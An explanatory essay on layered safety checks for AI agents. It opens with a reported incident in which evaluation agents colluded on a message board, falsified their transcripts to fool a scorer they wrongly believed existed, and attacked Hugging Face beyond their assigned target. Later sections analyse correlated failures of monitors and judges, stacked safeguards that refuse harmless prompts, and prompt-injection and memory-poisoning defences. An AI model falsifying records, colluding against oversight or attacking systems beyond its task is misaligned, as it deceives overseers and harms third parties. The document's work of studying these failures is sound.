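OpenAI was using the benchmark from *ExploitGym* (2026) to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability that it has to exploit. A successful attack reveals a *flag*, a piece of data that the agent submits as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents worked in isolated environments, without some of the usual safeguards, so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

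*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

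The three investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. This was far too much for them to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

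### An accurate paper and a wrong conclusion

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They took less than four hours to work out how to compute the correct flag for any task without attacking the target, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the full report.

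The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. They held back because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified vulnerability. In the published benchmark, *ExploitGym*, an attempt does succeed only if the agent captures the flag and a second AI agent reviews the full record and finds that the attempt used the intended vulnerability. The agents had read the *ExploitGym* paper, and their instructions also warned that other approaches would fail. But as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check.

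The agents read the paper correctly, but they mistakenly assumed that a judge described in it was also judging them. A careful person with the same documents might well have assumed the same.

Agents that had seen a computed flag soon began calling themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag's first appearance in their transcript and disqualify them. They warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

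### How the belief spread

About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had founded it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder said that the board could compute flags but couldn't use them, because the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". The message with this phrase gives no source for it.

The newcomer became the board's main organiser. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the organiser. It pursued three ways of getting round a check that OpenAI wasn't running: replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying transcripts, and interfering with the grading. Wijk and colleagues believe these projects made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack.

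An agent that found the same belief all over the board could easily take it for well confirmed. But another agent's agreement is evidence only if that agent would have been less likely to agree had the belief been false. The ratio

L = P(peer agrees | the scorer reads transcripts) / P(peer agrees | it does not)

measures this, and each independent agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the belief by L. A peer that knows only the paper will agree in either case, so L is 1 and the odds stay the same.

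Suppose an agent reads the paper and puts the odds at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If five peers who have read the same paper agree, the probability should still be 90%. If the agent mistakes them for independent witnesses with L = 3 each, it arrives at odds of 9 × 3⁵ = 2,187 to 1, or more than 99.9%. (These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody measured how confident the agents were.)

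Simon (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The Crowd in the Machine* using Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief counts as knowledge only if a causal chain connects it to the fact that makes it true. The agents got their belief from a document and from each other, not from contact with a scorer that read transcripts. In Simon's view, their agreement therefore grew while the evidence stayed the same.

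### What the logs show and what Simon infers

Simon worked from published accounts and had no access to the full transcripts. The logs that Wijk and colleagues quote show agents describing the transcript check as real, planning around it and handing those plans to others. They don't show how many agents learned of it from peers and how many read the paper themselves. Simon emphasises transmission between peers, and the handover to the organiser is a clear example. If most agents read the paper themselves, peers mattered less, but the agents still relied on a single source.

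Simon also compares the agents to a cult organised around a false belief. That seems too strong, because the belief came from the benchmark's documentation, and the agents tested other claims and dropped some of them. Simon says that the public record is too limited to measure how often agents challenged a wrong claim instead of adopting it.

### The claims that agents checked

Several claims on the board met some kind of test:

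| Claim | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can compute the flags | one agent compared a computed flag with the real one from its target | confirmed |
| Low memory makes the agents' environments reset | others reported resets without heavy memory use | dropped |
| The next wave of resets will come at a predicted time | agents watched for it | refuted |
| A message comes from the agent named in it | digital signatures | worked when the reader verified them |
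| The scorer reads transcripts | no completed test on record | still believed |

The comparison of flags was a proper test of the formula because the two flags would have differed if the formula had been wrong. The forecasts of resets were also tested against evidence, but several agents had already brought their plans forward because of one mistaken forecast.

The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because agents shut down after submitting and never saw their results. Some left behind "trip-wires", scripts that would report to the board when the scorer read the flag file. On 11 July, one recovered the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This was evidence about the scorer, but it didn't show whether anything read the transcripts.

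A better test would have been to submit a computed flag and see whether it passed. The organiser hoped that a trip-wire would report a pass or a fail, but Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which one did, and they couldn't determine how the last ambitious attempt ended. The agent that invented trip-wires held the belief firmly. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the evidence for the flag formula was more than 90% strong, but it took for granted that a "strict judge" would examine its methods.

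The agents began signing messages only on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys for verifying their messages and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without verifying it. Simon points out that even a verified signature shows only who made a claim, so signing the founder's message would have added no evidence that its claim about the scorer was true.

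### Tampering with the transcripts

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. By 11 July they had tools that could make a transcript show one command while the agent ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST".

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All were obvious, small-scale tests, and the steps the agents took to prepare the deception were still visible. Agents also tried to delete earlier entries, but the investigators found no case where this changed the real transcript.

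No scorer was reading the transcripts, but investigators later relied on them to find out what the agents had done. The false belief had led agents to damage evidence the investigators needed. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out, since a successful forgery would be hard to notice.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about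 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The two accounts are compatible, but the false belief matters more in one than in the other. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, the belief was the main reason for the attack, because an agent that knew a computed flag would pass had little left to learn. The search for solutions may also have depended on the belief, since an agent that could already compute its flag needed a solution mostly to make its success look legitimate.

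However, OpenAI reports that in May, an agent on an unrelated task searched Hugging Face for a file it needed, so agents could turn to the site without any belief about a scorer. Correcting the belief would probably have removed much of the motive for the July attack, but it would also have told the agents that they could cheat and pass.

### What each check could have acted on

Nobody has rerun the incident with the four kinds of check in place, so any claim about how each would have performed rests on analysis alone.

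The belief's origins would have passed a source check, because the paper and the task instructions were both genuine and deserved a high trust rating. Storing the belief as a claim made by the paper, as in Bengio and colleagues' design, would at least have left open whether OpenAI used the same judge. A provenance record would also have shown that many agreeing messages traced back to one paper. A rule against acting on messages from an unapproved channel would have done more to stop the attack, because it would have blocked the assignments and shared tools. But each agent could still have formed the false belief on its own by reading the paper.

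A consistency check would have found nothing that directly contradicted the belief. The paper, the instructions and the other agents all agreed with it, and the result that could have refuted it arrived only after an agent had shut down. However, Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents tried to falsify their actions but showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning, where a judge with the full transcript would have found their plans to cheat. A check could have caught this one tension. An agent alerted to it might have given up on tampering as pointless, or it might have started to disguise its reasoning, which would have made the investigation much harder.

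The goal check had far more evidence to use. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit a particular vulnerability, but they were trying to make a scorer accept something else. A check could have detected this mismatch without knowing whether the scorer read transcripts. The agents often detected it themselves. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Adding another thought to the agent's deliberation would probably have changed little here, so the goal check would have needed the power to stop the agent.

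The check would also have needed a rule for whose requests counted as instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated assignments from the board as legitimate instructions. Because the evaluation itself called for hacking, the check would have had to compare each attack's target with the assigned one instead of rejecting all hacking.

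The attack was the easiest part of the incident for a plan screen to recognise. A rule that allowed attacks only on the assigned target would have prohibited attacking Hugging Face, whatever the agents believed about the scorer. OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think the disabled safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions, though they didn't investigate this.

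Such a screen would have contained the false belief without preventing it, so the agents would still have had a reason to look for a way around it. OpenAI's network restrictions were already a form of containment, and the agents got past them. Copperhollow's ledger was never tested by agents looking for a way around it. The falsified transcripts also suggest that a screen could approve the command an agent appears to run while the agent runs another. The screen therefore has to check commands where they take effect, and agents must not be able to alter what it reads.

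The agents had an informal plan screen: any of them could veto another's proposal. When one asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But the agents mostly shared the same goal and the same belief about the scorer, and they didn't always have time to object. One agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when no one replied.

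## Do the errors of stacked checks multiply?

The agents' vetoes in the Hugging Face incident were weak protection because most of the agents shared one false belief. An extra check adds protection only if it catches harmful cases that the existing checks miss. Designers often estimate the benefit by multiplying miss rates. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases, the pair should miss 1%. This is correct only if the checks have *independent errors*, meaning that when one check misses a harmful case, the other is no more or less likely to miss it.

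### The arithmetic of layers

If n checks have independent errors and each misses a share p of harmful commands, the share that gets past all of them is pⁿ. With p = 10%, one check lets through 10%, two let through 1% and three let through 0.1%. Each added check stops fewer commands because fewer reach it. Out of 10,000 harmful commands, the first check stops 9,000 and the third stops 90.

Now add a *common-mode failure*, in which one shared cause makes every check miss at once. At the pumping station, the cause might be a stuck meter that every check reads. If this happens in 1% of cases and the errors are otherwise independent, the share that gets through is

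0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.

For 10,000 harmful commands, the two assumptions give these results:

| Number of checks | Let through with independent errors | Let through with common-mode failure | Share of the remainder stopped by the last check, with common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 89% |
| 2 | 100 | 199 | 82% |
| 3 | 10 | 110 | 45% |
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 8% |

Added checks bring diminishing returns in both cases, but for different reasons. With independent errors, each check stops fewer commands than the one before only because fewer are left, and it still removes 90% of the remaining danger. With a common-mode failure, that percentage also falls, and the remaining danger levels off near 1% however many checks the designers add.

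The fourth check stops about nine commands under either assumption, so it is about equally useful in both cases. But if the first three checks have a common-mode failure, making the shared cause half as likely would stop about 50 more commands, while any number of further checks would stop at most 10.

A floor of 1% would show up in tests with a few hundred harmful cases, but a very small product of error rates is much harder to confirm. Six independent checks should let through one harmful case in a million, and a tester would need millions of harmful cases to verify that. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates such software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

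### One specification, many programs

Engineers had relied on this assumption for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter accepts the majority's output. By the 1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Some advocates argued that, with voting, each program could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

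In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 programs written by students at two American universities. The students worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

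Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. The published test statistic implies that independent errors would have produced about 126. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of these failures came from the same few mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Drawing students from two universities didn't prevent this, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing may miss the common faults, because it is better at catching mistakes that only one programmer makes.

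Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, they had cautioned that the result may not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming may still work, but less reliably than the assumption of independence predicts.

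### Cases that are hard for every check

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why keeping programmers apart isn't enough: some inputs are difficult for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their reasoning to AI models that write code and models that review it. For two checks, let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that each misses case x. If the checks don't influence each other, the share of harmful cases that both miss is

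P(both miss) = E[a(X)] × E[b(X)] + Cov(a(X), b(X)).

The first term is the product of the average miss rates. The second is the covariance of the two checks' miss rates across cases, which is positive when cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose four fifths of harmful cases are easy, so that each check misses 5% of them, and one fifth are hard, so that each misses 30%. Each check then misses 10% on average, but the pair misses

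0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 2%,

twice what multiplication predicts. Nine tenths of those joint misses are hard cases. A third check of the same kind brings the total down to 0.55%. As the easy cases disappear, each further check divides the remainder by little more than three, instead of by ten.

If some cases are certain to get past every check, adding checks eventually stops reducing the remainder, as in the table above. The false note about pump B is such a case for any group of screens that take the pump's state from the agent's memory, even if entirely separate teams build them.

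The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of the harmful cases are disguised commands and the other half are plain commands with unusual consequences. One check misses 2% of the disguised commands and 18% of the plain ones, and a second check does the reverse. Each misses 10% on average, but both miss the same case only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of the time, about a third of the rate that independent errors would give. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, do better than independence. Independence is therefore a property of a pair of checks, since the same reviewer's errors may be nearly independent of one model's and mostly overlap with another's.

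### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

N-version programming now takes much less work, because AI agents can write in an afternoon what took a class of students weeks. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. They combined five coding tools with 23 language models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

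In the million-case test, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both sometimes failed, 81 consisted of two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs as each other.

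Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation better fits some smaller groups of failures, where the specification doesn't define how to measure an angle. The circle mistake looks like a plain error in geometry.

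Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tested every possible trio of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for over half of individual failures. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times. The programs in each language also failed together on exactly 419 cases, so these are probably the same cases each time. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program but not shared ones, because two programs that make the circle mistake outvote the third.

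Stacked safety checks can tolerate more individual failures than a vote can, because only one check has to catch the harm. But they share the trio's weakness, since adding a check with the same blind spot as the others doesn't help catch the harms they miss.

### Judges and rules for agent actions

These experiments tested programs that compute an answer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) examines the same question for checks on an agent's actions. It uses 1,119 actions, such as shell commands, of which 560 are labelled as ones to block, 379 as ones to allow and 180 as ones that call for a warning. The warning cases don't count towards either error rate.

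One layer is a set of 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four layers are LLM judges. Three are versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth is a model recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The judges receive the proposed action but not its human-written description, because many descriptions reveal that the action is dangerous.

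Yang reports two pairs that look almost equally good on paper:

| Pair | Miss rates separately | Joint rate if errors multiply | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Adding a second judge only halved the misses. Adding the rules to Opus cut its misses to less than an eighth, even though the rules alone are less accurate than the second judge.

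To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would let through the same share of harmful actions. If P is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for a pair, the number of *equivalent layers* is

n = ln P / ln g.

Independent errors give P = g² and therefore n = 2. If two checks have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same cases, P = g and n = 1. For the two judges, the calculation is

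ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.3,

and for the rules with Opus, where g is about 0.119, it is

ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.1.

By this measure, the second judge adds about a third of a layer, while the rules add a full one. The pair of a judge and the rules scores slightly above 2, but the excess means little because the pair missed seven actions and independence predicts about eight. Its 95% interval is 1.72 to 2.48, compared with 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges.

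### Counting referrals to a person

A check in this study could also refer an action to a human reviewer. The figures above count a referral as a catch, which assumes that a reviewer is available and will stop the action. Yang therefore repeated the analysis with referrals counted as misses.

The choice of whether to count referrals as catches mattered most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while no other judge referred more than 17. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted and 9.8% if they didn't, so it went from clearly the best judge to an ordinary one. Adding it to the three Claude judges seemed to stop 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of these were referrals. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting rule, and in each case counting referrals as catches made the judge with the most referrals look better.

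Neither rule is always right. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so referring a decision to a busy user may provide little protection. Ghanem adds that if a reviewer reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion, the reviewer's errors are no longer independent of the machine's.

With referrals counted as misses, the judges can be stacked one by one. The predictions below multiply the separate miss rates implied by Yang's counts:

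| Stack | Harmful actions let through, of 560 | Prediction if errors multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 76 | 76 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 32 | 1.6 |
| All four judges | 19 | 0.2 |
| All four judges and the rules | 2 | 0.02 |

The third judge stopped only three actions that the first two had missed. All four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 independent layers. The rules then stopped 17 of the remaining 19 actions. The three Claude judges and the rules, without GPT-5.5, would have let only 4 actions through.

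Judges from different companies failed together about as much as judges from a single company. Pairs of Claude judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.32 layers. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 were worth slightly more, between 1.34 and 1.44, and DeepSeek's pairs with each of the other four judges were worth between 1.26 and 1.34.

It isn't clear why the models fail together more often than expected. Yang tried to separate cases that are hard for everyone from weaknesses that the models share, and found that difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint failures, depending on the method. The rest may come from shared weaknesses, or the measure of difficulty may be incomplete. Disguised commands, such as encoded text, were a suspected cause, but two judges missed these together less often than other harmful actions.

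### A better rule set that added nothing

Yang also tested whether improving one layer improves the whole stack. Adding a set of rules for cloud services improved the rule layer on its own, lowering its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% with referrals counted as misses.

To measure the effect on a stack, Yang took each of the four possible trios of judges and counted the harmful actions that the trio missed but the rules caught. The total was 86 both before and after the improvement. Nearly all the newly caught actions concerned cloud services, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. No trio had let through any of the other newly caught actions either.

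A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns shows the reverse. It missed 85.7% of harmful actions, which would be a terrible result for a check on its own, but it caught 9 that had got past a trio. (Both totals can count the same action more than once, because it may get past several trios.)

The improvement also made the rules look less independent of Haiku. On the corpus that covers cloud services, the rules and Haiku together fell from 1.76 equivalent layers to 1.56, although the pair missed the same seven actions as before. The new rules had removed only misses that Haiku already covered, so Haiku shared a larger fraction of the misses that remained. A developer who wants to improve a stack should therefore start with the cases that get past every layer, which may be quite different from the cases that the weakest layer misses most often.

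A layer's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to what the layer adds, as this result shows. The result comes from one rule set and fewer than twenty newly caught actions, so it isn't evidence that better rules are usually wasted.

### How far Yang's result reaches

The contrast between rules and judges is fairly robust within the study. It reappeared when Yang collected new verdicts from fixed versions of the Claude models. The new verdicts mattered because the provider had previously used an older version of Opus to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for a newer one.

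The stronger claim, that rules and judges have independent errors, remains unproven. Yang decided in advance how much dependence would count as negligible, and no pair of a rule layer and a judge met that standard. The data contain too few joint misses to rule out moderate dependence. Yang also wrote the reports that introduced the rule layer, and all three collections of test actions come from the same project. The developers had already added rules to fix some of the misses that one collection exposed.

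A test on 558 risky pieces of code from another team's benchmark, RedCode-Exec, was less favourable. Every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the pairs that included rules scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and the pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Adding rules still helped more than adding another judge, but the errors no longer came close to multiplying.

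Independent errors also don't make up for a weak check. On the project's own actions involving cloud services and similar systems, the original rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful ones. Even if those misses were independent of the judge's, adding the rules to a judge would only about halve the number of harmful actions that get through.

Yang's layers also receive only the text of the proposed action, so even if their errors were completely independent, none of them could detect that "switch off pump A" is dangerous when pump B is off.

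Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, so the joint miss rate of 1.3% applies to harmful actions like those in Yang's collections, not to actions chosen by an attacker. Yang warns against relying on two equivalent layers to stop an attack aimed at the cases both miss. Attackers have defeated published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting to them.

An earlier measurement by Alotaibi and colleagues, which Yang uses for comparison, did include an adaptive attacker. It covered seven layers that protect a language model against jailbreaks, prompts meant to make it break its safety rules. All fifteen pairs of layers that they could measure tended to fail together. Every layer depended on the same underlying model, so the result doesn't show how a rule layer and a separate judge would perform against an adaptive attacker.

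### Training methods with shared weaknesses

Developers also stack methods for giving a model the right goals in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these methods would fail under the same conditions. They compare a single method that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to a stack of ten methods that each have a 1 in 10 chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, which makes the stack ten times as likely to fail as the single method.

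They consider seven methods and seven conditions that could defeat them. Five of the methods work within the way companies train models today or might fit into it:

- *Human feedback* trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- *AI feedback* replaces some or all of these people with a model that applies written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training* uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
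- *Debate* has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.

Dung and Mai judge that these methods are vulnerable as follows:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | no | no | no | unclear | no |
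| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Models learn to fake good behaviour early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Models collude with each other | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Training on a narrow task causes wider misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

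The first three methods have nearly identical columns because they all adjust a pretrained model using somebody's judgement of its output. Combining them adds little protection against the conditions they share. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and only the last condition defeats both. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

The remaining two methods have fewer weaknesses but cost more. One is Scientist AI, the model without goals proposed by Bengio and colleagues. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems and then trains stronger systems on the combined result. (For iterated amplification, the table that Dung and Mai give shows no vulnerability to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both.)

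These judgements come from reading and argument, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. A "yes" means only that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two methods with the same "yes" could still fail at different times.

Stacked layers still help when their failures are only partly correlated. Suppose a dangerous condition has a 20% chance of arising, and each of three methods then has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If the methods fail only under that condition, each fails 10% of the time overall, and all three fail together with probability 0.2 × 0.5³ = 2.5%. This is 25 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three overall rates, but only a quarter of the risk with one method. In software measurements, trios of AI-written programs failed less often than single programs on average, and a second judge halved the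 misses in Yang's test despite the heavy overlap.

Dung and Mai don't deny that such layers help, but they suggest that a method whose failures overlap little with the others may deserve priority over one that fails less often. Yang's figures show how much overlap can matter. The second judge missed 10.5% of harmful actions and brought the joint miss rate down to 5.2%. A check with independent errors could have missed 49% of them and achieved the same joint rate, since 0.105 × 0.49 is about 0.052. Nobody has comparable figures for training methods. Collecting them would take many advanced models that had turned out dangerous despite their training, and someone able to recognise that they were dangerous.

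## What further checks cost, and when they do harm

A check whose errors are independent of the others' can still be a poor addition if it blocks too many harmless actions. Layers in series release an action only if every one of them allows it, so each layer adds its own false alarms to the total. Suppose three layers each block 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another. Together they block

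1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%.

Three layers that each block 5% of actions would block 5% in total if they always blocked the same ones, and 15% if they never did. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. An agent would complete a 20-action task without interruption 36% of the time with one layer, and less than 5% of the time with three.

The next table follows a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, through three layers. Each layer misses 10% of harmful actions, and all errors are independent:

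| Layer | Harmful actions it stops | Harmless actions it blocks | Harmless actions blocked for each harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 49,950 | 56 |
| Second | 90 | 47,453 | about 530 |
| Third | 9 | 45,080 | about 5,000 |

Each layer stops a tenth as many harmful actions as the one before, but blocks nearly as many harmless ones. Whether the third layer is worth having depends on how serious the harm is. Five thousand short interruptions may be acceptable to keep a district from flooding, but not to prevent one misfiled email.

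Interruptions do little harm when the agent can wait or find another way, as Anthropic's coding agent usually can, but they are dangerous when the agent needs to act quickly. Suppose an agent controls a district's two flood pumps, and both have tripped in a storm. If a safeguard blocks a legitimate command to restart one of them because the request is unsigned, the district floods.

### Refusals that no single check would make

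The arithmetic assumes that the effect of stacking safeguards is the sum of their separate effects. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested that assumption on seven safeguards for a chat model, using 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The strictest safeguard alone led to 39 refusals. When the researchers ran each safeguard separately, 60 prompts were refused under at least one of them. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81, so the safeguards led to refusals on many of the same prompts. That overlap should have limited how many harmless prompts the full stack refused.

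The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven safeguards change the model's input rather than simply allowing or blocking. One adds an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, and the other replaces the user's prompt with altered copies and takes a majority vote on the answers. In the stack, these two caused refusals that neither caused alone, and they changed the model's behaviour before other safeguards examined it.

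The 83% figure is not a guide to everyday use, because the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. But the refusals brought users little protection, since attacks succeeded about as often against five of the seven safeguards as they did with no defence. None of the four pairs of safeguards the researchers tested stopped more attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

The number of false alarms also depends on where a check is placed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guardrails for agents that act in the physical world. The classifier Llama Guard raised false alarms in 18.39% of harmless cases when it checked the agent's plans, but in only 2.68% when it checked what the agent perceived. When Llama Guard checked perception, the agent completed 59.20% of safe tasks, close to the 61.87% it completed unguarded. When another guardrail, EMBGuard,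 checked plans, the agent completed only 45.15%. Giving EMBGuard the agent's camera image raised completion to 50.67%, but the image also diluted the signs of danger, so more attacks got through.

### What the second check added in LlamaFirewall

For agents that use software tools, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, measured two checks separately and together. Meta uses the system in its own products. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for known attack phrasing in incoming text. AlignmentCheck is a large language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether each step still serves the user's request, so it works as a goal check. The test used AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank and other environments:

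| Checks in place | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

The effect of adding a second check depends on which one is already in place. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard lowers the attack success rate by 5.8 percentage points and the task completion rate by 4.3 points. Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck lowers the attack success rate by only 1.1 points and the task completion rate by just 0.4.

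The first of these percentages is a share of runs under attack, and the second is a share of ordinary runs. If one run in a thousand is under attack, adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard loses about 750 completed tasks for each attack it stops. At the same attack rate, adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck loses about 360, and using PromptGuard alone loses about 70. A bank might accept any of these losses to prevent a fraudulent transfer, but they are probably too high for an assistant that books restaurants.

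The table also shows how far the two checks' errors overlapped. The agent with both checks completed 42.7% of tasks, close to the 42.4% expected if their false alarms were independent. Against that agent, 1.75% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 1.2% expected if the checks' misses were independent. Combining the checks therefore lost almost as many tasks as independent errors would have, but gave somewhat less protection, a shortfall Yang also measured in pairs of judges.

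Chennabasappa and colleagues got these figures by scanning stored records of ten models' runs rather than running the agents again. They counted every flagged run as a failed task, but a live agent might have recovered from the refusal, so the checks could reduce task success by less than reported. The protection could also be weaker than reported, because the attacks all used the "important message" wording and no attacker could adapt to the checks.

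AlignmentCheck also needs a capable model. With small models such as Llama 3.2 1B, it still blocked attacks but stopped so much legitimate work that the agent became far less useful. Using a smaller model to save money may therefore cause more false alarms.

### Four memory defences on harmless conversations

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against poisoned memory, alone and in combination, on an agent that read five long conversations and then answered 255 questions about them. He included no attacks, because most of an agent's traffic involves none. He ran every condition three times.

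*Sanitisation* blocks conversation turns that contain phrases typical of planted instructions. *Provenance checking* blocks turns that didn't come from the user. *Anomaly detection* asks a language model whether each turn looks suspicious before the agent stores anything from it. The *reranker* asks a language model whether to trust each memory when the agent retrieves it. The changes in accuracy and tokens are relative to an agent with no defence:

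| Defence | What it blocked | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
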